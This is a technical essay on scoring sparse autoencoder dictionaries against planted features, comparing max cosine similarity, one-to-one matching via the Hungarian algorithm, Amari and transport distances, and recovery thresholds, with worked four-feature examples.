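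The closest published version of this correction seems to come from research comparing whole neural networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the claim that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Researchers test this by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are, often reporting the highest score over all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues showed that these scores rise with network size even when the activations are unrelated. One reason, which also inflates MMCS, is that the largest of M random scores can grow with √(log M).

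Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the two sets of activations no longer correspond, and recompute the score many times. The calibrated score is

max((score − τ) / (highest possible score − τ), 0)

where τ is normally the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The shuffled scores have to go through every step of the original analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

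The correction changed the conclusion for some measures but not others. For one standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two networks agree on which inputs are neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration.

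Using a high percentile instead of the average guards against luck, which matters most in small tests. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, a random dictionary's score typically varies by about 0.03 between draws, so a result slightly above the average could be chance. With thousands of features, the variation is negligible.

A dictionary can score below chance, so setting negative values to zero, as Gröger and colleagues do, would hide a useful warning in planted-feature tests. In the four-feature example, the chance level with the sign kept is 0.52. Four copies of f1 score 0.25, or about −0.6 after rescaling, because unlike random directions they don't cover the space.

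The correction also doesn't change the ranking of dictionaries of the same size, so it can't fix MMCS's bias toward merged latents. In the four-feature example, the dictionary with the merged d3 still scores higher than the one with f2 in its place, about 0.7 to 0.5.

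## What changes when each latent can be matched only once?

MMCS scores merged latents too highly because one latent can be the closest match for several planted features at once. One-to-one matching rules this out. It pairs planted features with latents so that nothing appears in more than one pair, and it chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. The average over those pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

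MCC = (1/n) · max over matchings of Σ |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over the n pairs (i, j) in the matching

Here n is the smaller of the number of planted features and the number of latents. O'Neill and colleagues used MCC to evaluate SAEs in 2024. Song and colleagues later proposed it as a measure of consistency between training runs. They define it this way on decoder directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same definition. Patil and colleagues use the same kind of matching but keep the sign of the cosine.

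In the four-feature example, the best matching pairs f1 with d1, f4 with d4, f3 with d3 and f2 with d2:

MCC = (1 + 1 + 0.707 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.727

The one-to-one score is lower than the MMCS of 0.854 only because of f2. The closest latent to f2 is d3, with a cosine of 0.707, but d3 is matched to f3, so f2 is matched to d2, with a cosine of 0.20. Matching f2 to d3 instead would leave f3 with d2, which is perpendicular to f3, and the average would fall to 0.677.

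If an SAE has at least as many latents as planted features, its MCC can't exceed its MMCS when both use absolute cosines, because the latent matched to a feature is never closer to it than the feature's closest latent. With fewer latents than features, the same argument applies to the latents, so MCC can't exceed the learned-to-planted score but can exceed the planted-to-learned one. The bound can fail if only MCC uses absolute cosines. For example, a dictionary of −f1, −f2, −f3 and −f4 has an MCC of 1, but its MMCS with the sign kept is 0.

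The gap between the two scores shows how much the score falls when features with the same closest latent can't all be matched to it. This gap can be small in large dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs with 32,768 latents from different training runs and finds that the average maximum cosine is only slightly higher than the average matched cosine. The latents that scored higher without the one-to-one rule were those whose closest counterpart was already matched to another latent.

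### The Hungarian algorithm

Four features and four latents allow 24 matchings, but twenty of each allow more than 10^18. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all. Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 and named it for the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, whose earlier work it builds on.

The algorithm minimises a total cost, so the cosines first have to become costs. Using 1 − |cos| makes an exact match free. The algorithm then works on the table of costs, with one row per feature and one column per latent:

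1. Subtract the smallest number in each row from the whole row, then do the same for each column.
2. Look for a complete matching that uses only zeros. If there is one, stop.
3. Otherwise, draw the fewest lines through rows and columns that cover every zero. Subtract the smallest uncovered number from all the uncovered entries, add it wherever two lines cross, and go back to step 2.

Subtracting a number from every entry in a row doesn't change which matching is best, because every complete matching uses exactly one entry from that row, so its total falls by that number. The same is true of columns, and step 3 amounts to a combination of such changes. No entry ever becomes negative, so a complete matching made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total.

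After step 1, the four-feature example looks like this:

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| f2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.71 |
| f3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.71 |
| f4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both f2 and f3 have their only zero under d3, so there is no complete matching yet. Three lines cover all the zeros: the rows of f1 and f4 and the column of d3. The smallest uncovered number is the 0.49 for f2 and d2, and subtracting it creates a zero there, which completes the matching. In effect, the algorithm moves f2 from d3 to d2 because the loss is 0.507, compared with 0.707 for moving f3.

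If one dictionary is larger, the code can pad the smaller one with dummy entries that have zero similarity to everything, then ignore any pair that includes a dummy.

The running time of standard algorithms for one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the dictionary width, so doubling the width can take eight times as long. Memory grows with the square of the width. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each produce about 1.1 billion cosines, which take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. With a million latents on each side, the cosines would take up 4 terabytes.

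MCC is more stable than the matching behind it. If no cosine changes by more than 0.01, MCC can't change by more than 0.01 either, since that is true of the average for every possible matching. But the matching itself can change unless the alternatives are clearly worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this in a proof, where small enough errors leave the best matching unchanged if distinct features are separated by a fixed margin. Merged latents have no such margin. If d2 had leaned slightly towards f3 instead of f2, then f2 would have been matched with d3, and the MCC would still have been 0.727. Anyone who uses the matching to label individual latents could therefore get different labels with the same score.

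### Greedy matching and mutual nearest neighbours

Greedy matching, a simpler method, repeatedly takes the largest cosine left in the table and crosses out its row and column. Its total is at least half of the best possible total, because each pair it takes can block at most two pairs of the best matching, neither with a larger cosine.

*On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif) gives an example with three original directions and three learned ones, and counts a match only when the cosine is above 0.99. Dashes mark cosines below that cutoff.

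| | Learned 1 | Learned 2 | Learned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | – |
| Original 2 | 0.997 | – | – |
| Original 3 | – | – | 0.995 |

Greedy matching takes the 0.998 pair first. This uses up the only acceptable match for original 2, so only two of the three directions count as found. Pairing original 1 with learned 2 and original 2 with learned 1 would have found all three.

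The example lowers a greedy version of MCC less, because MCC has no cutoff. The four directions are close enough that the leftover pair, original 2 and learned 2, is at most about 13 degrees apart, so its cosine is at least 0.97. The greedy average is at least 0.989, compared with 0.996 for the best matching.

Ties can do more harm. In the four-feature example, after greedy matching pairs the two exact matches, d3 is equally close to f2 and f3. The score is 0.727 if d3 is matched to f3 and 0.677 if it is matched to f2.

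Another option is to accept a pair only if each member is the other's closest match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used these mutual nearest neighbours to compare SAEs trained on language models before and after some of the models' weights were removed. The paper also reported counts of greedy matches and of latents with any close match, but used mutual nearest neighbours as its main measure because it was the most conservative. For a given cutoff, greedy matching includes every mutual nearest-neighbour pair and may add others, so its count is never lower. Mutual nearest neighbours are also easy to compute, since they depend only on the largest entry in each row and column of the similarity table, which a program can find without storing the whole table.

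Unlike the best matching, mutual nearest neighbours can leave features and latents unpaired, as they do with d2 and one of f2 and f3 in the four-feature example. That seems a fairer description of the dictionary than pairing f2 with d2, but the average over the three remaining pairs is 0.902, which makes sense only alongside the number of pairs. The Hungarian algorithm can also separate mutual nearest neighbours if doing so raises the total, as it does with original 1 and learned 1 in Chevallier and colleagues' example.

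### Choosing what to divide by

The table below gives several scores for variations on the four-feature example. The third column of numbers divides the matched total by the four planted features instead of by n.

| Dictionary | MMCS | MCC | Matched total / 4 | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: d1, d2, d3, d4 | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.75 |
| Without the near-copy d2 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.677 | 1.00 |
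| f1 alone | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| All four features, plus four copies of d3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| With f2 in place of the merged d3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| With a second copy of d3 in place of d2 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.75 |

Deleting d2 raises MCC from 0.727 to 0.902 without improving the dictionary, because the worst of the four pairs disappears. A dictionary that contains only f1 gets a perfect score.

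Dividing by the smaller size therefore does not penalize a narrow dictionary for the features it misses. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, 80 latents scored 0.75 on 800 planted features, even though at least 720 features had no latent of their own. Dividing the same total by 800 would give 0.075. The formula also does not penalize a wide dictionary for surplus latents. When Song and colleagues used 160 latents for 80 features, the score was 0.95, and the 80 unmatched latents did not affect it.

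Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is designed for SAEs with fewer latents than planted features, so an SAE of the recommended width could get a perfect MCC with three quarters of the features unmatched. They argue that a good SAE should still learn clean directions in this setting. On that view, it is right for MCC to measure only how good the available latents are. The choice of denominator doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs of the same width, which is their main use for the score. But this one makes MCC unsuitable for comparing SAEs of different widths.

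MCC also scores a narrow SAE only on the features it recovers best. If one SAE learned the 4,096 most common features in the benchmark and another learned 4,096 rare ones, both would have an MCC of 1.

*Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) avoids one of these problems by always averaging over the true factors. When its networks have more latents than there are factors, it pads the factors with random noise channels until the numbers are equal, finds the matching, and leaves the noise channels out of the average. The denominator is therefore the number of true factors, as it is in MCC for a wide dictionary. Dividing by the number of planted features for narrow dictionaries too would make scores comparable across widths, but a narrow SAE could then never reach 1.

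### Merges, splits and leftover pairs

Matching each latent only once corrects the most perverse result of MMCS, which is that mixing features can raise the score. Replacing the merged d3 with f2 lowered MMCS from 0.854 to 0.750, but it raises MCC from 0.727 to 0.750. A latent that mixes k perpendicular features equally now contributes 1/√k once instead of k times, which is less than the 1 it would contribute by matching a single feature exactly. For the single-latent SAE in *Feature Hedging*, MMCS scored the latent that mixed two features higher than the clean one, 0.61 to 0.50, whereas MCC scores the clean latent higher, 1.00 to 0.97.

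A dictionary can still earn full credit for a merge by repeating it. In the last row of the table, two copies of d3 are matched with f2 and f3, which gives an MCC of 0.854, higher than the 0.750 for the dictionary that contains three planted features exactly. Matching also doesn't help when every latent is off by the same amount. In the experiment with colours and shapes, each of the four diagonals can be paired with a different planted direction 45 degrees away, so MCC is 0.707, the same as MMCS.

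When an SAE splits a feature over several latents, one-to-one matching counts only one of them. For example, two latents might be 0.95 f1 + 0.31 g and 0.95 f1 − 0.31 g, where g is perpendicular to all the planted features. When both fire equally, g cancels out and f1 remains. MCC matches f1 to one latent, with a score of 0.95, and the other is either matched to a feature it doesn't resemble or left unmatched.

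MCC penalizes duplicate latents only when they take the place of a latent for another feature, which depends on the dictionary's width. If there are four latents for four features and two latents represent f1, another feature is left without one, and MCC falls by up to a quarter. If a fifth latent covers that feature, splitting f1 between two latents has almost no effect.

The leftover pairs also make the average harder to interpret. MCC has to form n pairs, so a feature that the SAE missed entirely is paired with a latent left over from the other matches. The cosine of such a pair is close to chance and can pull down an otherwise good score. In the example, the pair f2–d2 has a cosine of 0.20, while the other three pairs have cosines of 1, 1 and 0.707. A histogram of the matched cosines would distinguish a few bad pairs from many mediocre ones.

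### Feature uniqueness

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's feature uniqueness, the number of distinct closest features divided by the number of latents, can reveal duplicate latents that don't lower MCC. It is 0.75 for the four-feature example, however d3's tie between f2 and f3 is broken. It is 0.50 for the dictionary that adds four copies of d3 to a perfect set, even though MMCS and MCC are both 1.

Uniqueness ignores how close the matches are, so a high value alone isn't evidence of recovery. A uniqueness of 0.88 in the benchmark is about what 4,096 random latents would get if each were equally likely to be closest to any of the 16,384 features. Uniqueness also can't reach 1 when the SAE has more latents than there are planted features. For example, 160 latents can cover at most 80 features if only 80 were planted, so their uniqueness can't exceed 0.50.

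### Matching in independent component analysis

The name MCC comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals, such as recordings of several people talking at once. ICA can't determine the order, sign or scale of the original signals, so scores for it must ignore all three.

Ilmonen, Nordhausen and colleagues (2012), in *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices*, describe checking a method in a simulation by comparing either the recovered signals with the true ones or the matrices that mix and unmix them. The name "mean correlation coefficient" fits the comparison of signals, where each term is a correlation. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement* uses the name in this sense, with rank correlations. SAE researchers mostly apply the formula to decoder directions, where each term is a cosine similarity.

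Dictionary learning research matched directions one-to-one before SAE research did. *Compressed Online Dictionary Learning for Fast fMRI Decomposition* (2016) compares sets of brain maps learned from full and compressed data. It finds the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, then averages the absolute similarities of the pairs.

For comparing matrices, one of the most popular ICA scores is the Amari index. Let A hold the true directions as its columns and B the learned ones, with d of each in d dimensions. The matrix C = A⁻¹B then describes each learned direction as a mixture of true ones. If recovery is perfect, C has a single non-zero entry in every row and column. The index measures how much else there is:

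Amari index = (1/2d) · [Σᵢ (Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ| / maxⱼ |cᵢⱼ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |cᵢⱼ| / maxᵢ |cᵢⱼ| − 1)]

For the four-feature example, C is the table of cosines. The rows contribute 0.98 for f1, which has a near-copy, and 0.28 for f2. The columns contribute 0.20 for d2 and 1 for the merged d3. The total is 2.47, and dividing by 8 gives 0.31, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 3 is the worst. So the index picks up both the duplicate and the merge without pairing latents with features, whereas MCC uses only the cosines of matched pairs.

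Papers scale the index differently, so published values can't always be compared directly. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) divides by 2d, as above. Ilmonen and colleagues divide by d, which would give 0.62, and *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources* (2022) doesn't divide at all, which would give 2.47. Ilmonen and colleagues also point out that reordering rows or flipping their signs doesn't change the index, but stretching some rows more than others does, so the row lengths have to be standardised first.

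Superposition is the larger obstacle for SAEs, because A has an inverse only if there are exactly as many directions as dimensions. Replacing C with the table of cosines doesn't solve the problem, because the index adds up every small overlap. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the absolute cosine between two planted features averages about 0.03. Each row and column contains more than 16,000 of these overlaps, so a perfect dictionary would get an Amari index of about 470 instead of 0.

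### Distances between dictionaries

The Frobenius distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. It is a poor way to compare dictionaries by itself because, as *Image patch analysis of sunspots and active regions. II* (2015) notes, it can be large for two dictionaries with the same elements in a different order. That paper instead compares the subspaces the dictionaries span, which don't depend on the order. But the four latents in the example span the same four-dimensional space as the planted features, so the distance between the subspaces would be zero. It would also be zero for any two dictionaries that each span the whole space, as SAE dictionaries usually do.

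Choosing the best order and signs before taking the Frobenius distance brings back MCC. Two unit vectors with cosine c are a squared distance of 2 − 2c apart, so for two dictionaries of m unit vectors

(smallest Frobenius distance)² = 2m · (1 − MCC)

The two scores use the same matching and always rank dictionaries of a given size in the same way.

Allowing the best rescaling as well changes the result slightly, because the squared distance between a feature and the nearest multiple of a latent is 1 − c². Ilmonen and colleagues' minimum distance index works like this. It finds the order, signs and scales that bring the product of the estimated unmixing matrix and the true mixing matrix closest to the identity, using the Hungarian algorithm for the order. The index runs from 0 for perfect recovery to 1 when all the rows of that product point in the same direction. Applied to decoder directions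 when the d planted features are perpendicular, it becomes

√((d − highest matched total of cos²) / (d − 1))

The four-feature example scores 0.70. Squaring makes weak matches count for less and can change the matching. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 sum to less than 0.6 and 0.6, but their squares sum to more.

All of these matched distances need dictionaries of equal size. Chevallier and colleagues propose a distance based on optimal transport, the problem of moving material from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each of the m planted features holds 1/m of the material, and each latent must receive an equal share. The penalty for a move depends on the distance √(2 − 2|cos|) between the two directions, so order, sign and length don't matter. If the dictionaries are the same size and the penalty is the square of this distance, the optimal plan is a one-to-one matching with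 a total penalty of 2 · (1 − MCC).

When the numbers of features and latents differ, a feature can divide its share among several latents, but every feature and every latent must still be matched. Under MCC, the extra features or latents can go unmatched. Averaging the cosines over the optimal transport plan puts the result on the same scale as MCC, and gives 0.25 for f1 alone and 0.68 for the four planted features plus four copies of d3. MCC is 1 in both cases. The transport score still doesn't penalize one kind of redundancy, since a dictionary that contains every planted feature exactly twice would get a perfect score.

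Chevallier and colleagues tested the distance while an algorithm learned 50 planted directions in 20 dimensions from noisy data. The distance registered changes from the first iterations, and its values hardly depended on the amount of noise. They count this weak dependence on noise as an advantage, but it could also mean the distance is insensitive to errors caused by noise. They also suggest weighting the directions unequally, for example by how often each occurs. In a planted-feature test, missing a common feature would then increase the distance more than missing a rare one.

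## How close must a match be to count as recovery?

A recovery threshold is the minimum cosine similarity at which a planted feature counts as found. It turns the table of cosines into a percentage, such as "43% of features recovered", which is easier to interpret than an average cosine. But the percentage depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses, and published thresholds range from 0.7 or lower to 0.99.

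### Recall and precision at a threshold

For a threshold t, the two basic counts are:

recall(t) = planted features with at least one latent at cosine t or above / all planted features

precision(t) = latents with at least one planted feature at cosine t or above / all latents

They correspond to the two directions of MMCS, but count matches instead of averaging similarities. The same two terms can also describe when a latent fires, which is a separate question. Both counts allow one latent to match several features, and several latents to match one feature.

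One-to-one recall and precision both use K(t), the largest possible number of feature–latent pairs in which every pair has a cosine of at least t and no feature or latent appears in more than one pair. Recall is K(t) divided by the number of planted features, and precision is K(t) divided by the number of latents.

The matching used for MCC maximizes total cosine, not the number of pairs that reach the threshold, so counting the pairs in it that do can give a lower number than K(t). Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and f1 has cosines of 1.00 and 0.90 with two latents, while f2 has 0.90 and 0.85 with the same two. Matching f1 to the first latent and f2 to the second gives the highest total, 1.85, but only one pair reaches the threshold. Swapping the latents lowers the total to 1.80, but both pairs reach the threshold.

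The four-feature example gives these counts:

| Threshold | Recall | One-to-one recall | Precision | One-to-one precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.90 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.99 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

At a cosine threshold of 0.90, f1 and f4 count as recovered. Three latents pass because d2 is a near-copy of f1, but only two of them can be matched to different features. At 0.70, the merged latent d3 also barely passes for both f2 and f3, with a cosine of 0.707 to each. If a latent can match more than one feature, all four features then count as recovered, and raising the threshold to 0.71 would halve recall.

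A threshold above 0.707 removes the reward that MMCS gives for merging features. Replacing d3 with f2 lowers MMCS but raises recall at a threshold of 0.90 from 2/4 to 3/4. Latents that mix in less of a second feature can still pass the threshold. The mixed latent in *Feature Hedging* has a cosine of 0.97 with its main feature, so it counts as a recovery at 0.95 but not at 0.99.

An SAE's width limits its one-to-one recall and precision. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't exceed a recall of 0.25 on 16,384 planted features, and one with four times as many latents as features can't exceed a precision of 0.25.

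Papers use the terms "precision" and "recall" loosely. For example, Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations of a toy network that represented 22 features well. His "recovery precision" is the share of those 22 features that have a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. This is recall, since precision would be the share of the 128 latents that match a feature.

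### What each threshold allows

A cosine of 0.8 may sound close to 1, but it leaves a wide angle:

| Cosine | Angle | Share of the feature the latent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 75% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 51% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 36% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 19% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% |

The last column, 1 − cos², is the fraction of the feature's squared length that remains as error when the latent alone reconstructs the feature, at the strength that minimizes this error.

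A cosine threshold of 0.8 can count two sets of decoder directions as the same even when one reconstructs the data much better than the other. In an experiment on a small language model, Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE random decoder directions and let each one move during training, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8 (within about 37 degrees). This SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 58% when the directions were fixed at their starting points and 85% when they could move freely.

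The angles also determine when a one-to-one rule affects recall. If a latent is within 26 degrees of two features, those features are at most 52 degrees apart. So when the threshold angle is less than half the angle between the two closest planted features, no latent can match two of them, and recall is the same with or without the rule. For perpendicular features, any cosine threshold above 0.707 guarantees this. Precision can still differ, because several latents can match the same feature at any threshold.

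The threshold also needs to be high enough that random directions rarely pass it, which is easy in hundreds of dimensions but not in eight. In 8 dimensions, about 0.09% of random directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature, so with 128 random latents, about 11% of features would pass Bal's test. His SAEs scored between 0.11 and 1.00, depending on their type and sparsity. The perfect score came from a TopK SAE with four active latents, and the lowest came from a TopK SAE that allowed 13, which did no better than random directions would.

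### The 0.99 convention

The strictest of these thresholds comes from research on signals and images. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published K-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between finding sparse coefficients for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary one direction at a time. To test it, they planted 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 signals, each a mixture of three directions, with various amounts of noise. For each planted direction they found the closest learned one and computed

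1 − |cos(planted, learned)|

A value below 0.01 counted as a success. This is equivalent to measuring recall with a threshold of 0.99, ignoring sign and not requiring one-to-one matches. The experiment was modelled on earlier work, so parts of the convention may be older.

Later papers kept the rule but used different names for the result. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) uses the same 0.01 cutoff for its dictionary recovery rate. *ℓ1-K-SVD* (2014) reports an atom detection rate, which is the share of planted directions with an absolute cosine above 0.99, and says this cutoff ensures "near-accurate" recovery. With 200 training signals, the paper's new algorithm found 40% of the directions, and K-SVD found fewer than 20%. The paper also reports a distance between the dictionaries that has no cutoff. Not every paper followed the convention. *Efficient Dictionary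 Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) accepts anything above 0.95.

### Thresholds in SAE research

Most recent SAE papers use a looser threshold than 0.99, and few derive it from anything. An exception is the rule that Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use for their feature recovery rate. A planted feature counts as recovered if some latent's absolute cosine with it is at least

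τ = cos(θ / 3)

where θ is the angle between the two closest planted features. For 256 random features in 48 dimensions, τ was 0.946, which means that the closest pair was about 57 degrees apart and a latent had to be within 19 degrees of a feature.

The rule is meant to make each match unique. The cones of acceptable directions around different features can't overlap, so no latent can match two of them. A cutoff of θ/2 would be enough for that, but θ/3 also ensures that a matched latent is at least twice as far from every other feature as from its own. However, the formula for θ keeps the sign of the cosine while the recovery test ignores it, so two features that point in nearly opposite directions could still share a latent.

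The rule adapts to the data, but it depends on a single pair of features. If two planted features have a cosine of 0.95, the threshold for all the others rises to 0.994. Because the threshold varies, a recovery rate of 90% allows errors of different sizes on different data. The threshold would be 0.87 for the perpendicular features of the four-feature example. For the 3,200 directions that Korznikov and colleagues planted in 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.94, compared with the 0.8 they used.

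Chen and colleagues tested a training method that adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a chosen frequency. They proved that, under certain conditions, a simplified version learns at least one latent for each feature whose cosine with that feature gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the problem grows. Any threshold would then give the same answer, but the threshold did matter in their simulations. One simulation varied how often features appeared together. The overlap between two features was the share of one feature's data points that also contained the other. Recovery fell sharply as the largest overlap approached 1/16, which is 1/√m for the m planted features. A histogram of each latent's best cosine had a clear peak of well-aligned latents only when the largest overlap was below that value.

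In another simulation, with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, their method and a TopK SAE both recovered nearly all the features. Each had 16,384 latents, at least 12,288 of them surplus. The surplus latents had no effect on the recovery rate because it measures recall.

The main choices in recent papers are:

| Source | Threshold | Matching | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | cos(θ/3), e.g. 0.946 | closest latent, sign dropped | planted features |
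| Korznikov and colleagues | 0.8 | closest latent, sign kept | planted features |
| Plascencia | 0.95 | one-to-one, sign kept | planted features |
| Bal | 0.90 | closest latent, sign dropped | features the toy network represents |
| Borobia and colleagues | 0.5 to 0.9, mainly 0.7 | mutual nearest neighbours | latents of another SAE |

Plascencia took his criterion from a published open problem that had already fixed the data, training procedure and definitions of success, so he couldn't adjust the threshold after seeing the results. Bal calls 0.90 a standard threshold, although some latents that pass it never fire for their feature. Borobia and colleagues reported five thresholds.

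The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that percentages from such different tests don't belong on one scale. In one of its examples, Korznikov and colleagues count features above 0.8, while Chanin reports mean matched cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 on other synthetic data. Neither measure can be converted into the other, because a mean of 0.79 is possible both when no match reaches 0.8, if all are at 0.79, and when nearly 99% do, if those are at 0.8 and the rest are at zero. The main recovery scores in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, MCC and feature uniqueness, have no threshold.

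### The diffuse-phase experiment

Plascencia's study shows how much a strict threshold can leave out. He counted an SAE as achieving full recovery only if every planted feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. None of his 200 SAEs (20 for each of ten combinations of settings) met this test. Together they made 215 of 51,200 possible matches (256 per SAE), or 0.42%, and 156 of them made none.

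Most of the matches behind the 0.42% figure came from the wider SAEs. Nine of the ten combinations used 256 latents and one used 512. The 20 SAEs with 512 latents matched 3.6% of their features on average, accounting for about 184 of the 215 matches. The other 180 SAEs matched roughly 0.07%.

Plascencia also counted the features whose best cosine was at least 0.90. The table shows those counts and the median best cosines for the six combinations in which half of the features belonged to parent–child pairs.

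| L1 penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | At 0.90 or above | Matched at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.472 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.512 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.572 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.727 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.584 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.712 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 0.90 column doesn't use one-to-one matching, but that makes no practical difference here. A latent can match two features only if they are within 52 degrees of each other, which is very unlikely for random features in 64 dimensions.

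Even the worst of these SAEs had medians well above chance, which is about 0.34 for random dictionaries with 256 latents and 0.37 for those with 512. They had therefore learned something about the planted features, though the 0.95 criterion alone would not show this for most of them. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase, in which the SAEs reconstruct the data almost perfectly with latents that are partly aligned with the planted features but far from matching them.

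The three scores also rank the settings differently. At the same width, a penalty of 0.01 gave a slightly higher median than 0.001, but it produced no features above 0.90, while 0.001 produced about 15 per SAE. Most features must have had similar, mediocre cosines under the stronger penalty, while some were matched much better than others under the weaker one. The best of the narrower SAEs had a higher median than the wider ones but fewer good matches at either threshold. Someone choosing a penalty or width from this table would need to decide whether many rough matches are better than a few close ones.

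The study's other main result, that no latent merged two features, also depends on a threshold. A latent counted as a merge only if it was within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two planted features, or about 3 degrees from the plane that contains them. But a latent could be 18 degrees from a planted feature and still count as recovering it. A latent made mostly of two features, with a modest amount of something else, would therefore count as neither a recovery nor a merge, so the result rules out clean merges of two features but not mixtures like this.

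Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with a faster and more common procedure, covering all 165 combinations of settings in the original problem. Again there were no full recoveries and no merges, and the SAEs matched at most 4.6% of the features on average under any combination. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features. For them, the share of features matched is more informative than whether they achieved full recovery.

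### Curves over thresholds

A paper can plot recall at every threshold from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one. The curve starts at or near 100% and falls as the threshold rises. Plotting it requires only the best cosine for each planted feature, which is already needed to compute recall at a single threshold. Readers can then look up recall at whichever threshold they prefer.

As long as no best cosine is negative, the area under the recall curve equals MMCS, the mean of the best cosines. In the four-feature example, recall is 1 up to a threshold of 0.707 and 0.5 from there to 1, so the area is 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.293 = 0.854. Likewise, the area under the precision curve equals the learned-to-planted score, 0.922.

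A single threshold is most misleading when two SAEs' recall curves cross. The two SAEs from earlier both have an MMCS of 0.93, but one finds 90 of 100 features exactly and the other is about 22 degrees off on all of them. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 leaves the first SAE's recall at 90% but drops the second's from 100% to zero.

A single threshold works well when the best cosines form two separate clusters, one near 1 and the other near chance, because any threshold in the gap gives the same count. The 2023 research update on language-model SAEs described a pattern like this, with clusters near 0.3 and near 1. In Plascencia's SAEs, however, the count depended heavily on the threshold. At the best penalty for 256 latents, about one feature per SAE had a cosine above 0.95, 23 were above 0.90, and half were above roughly 0.73. Moving the threshold by 0.05 changed the count by a factor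 of nearly 20. When there is no room for a curve, reporting recall at two well-separated thresholds, such as 0.8 and 0.95, is an easy way to check for this sensitivity.

The same check would help interpret the most striking contrast in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features at a threshold of 0.8. A BatchTopK SAE, which shares its budget of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered three. The TopK result leaves little doubt, but the other 3,197 features in the BatchTopK test could have scored near the chance level of 0.35, or many could have scored 0.75, just below the threshold.

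For planted features, Chen and colleagues reported recovery at one threshold, along with histograms of the cosines. They also plotted a threshold curve, but for a language-model SAE. It shows what share of the SAE's latents have a close counterpart in every other training run as the definition of "close" gets stricter.

### Splitting the count by frequency

Even a full curve combines results for common and rare features, which SAEs may recover at very different rates. Chen and colleagues made half of their planted features rarer than the rest. When the rare features appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones, the basic version of their method recovered far fewer of them. A version that set different target frequencies for different groups of latents still recovered a good share of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as common.

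The disadvantage doesn't always fall on rare features. Borobia and colleagues divided the latents of a language-model SAE into five groups by how often they fired, then checked which had a mutual nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 0.7 or above, in an SAE trained after pruning 30% of the model's weights. Of the rarest fifth, 76% had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The overall rate of 52% hides this fivefold difference. Firing rate predicted whether a latent had a match about as well at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. Because these matches are between two learned dictionaries, they don't show that the rare latents were correct.

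Plascencia's table has the same problem. In the settings shown above, 64 of the 256 features were children that appeared 32 times less often than the others, and the medians and counts pool the two groups. He notes that his experiment can't separate the effect of the parent–child relationship from the effect of rarity. Separate curves for the common and rare features would at least show which ones the SAEs missed.

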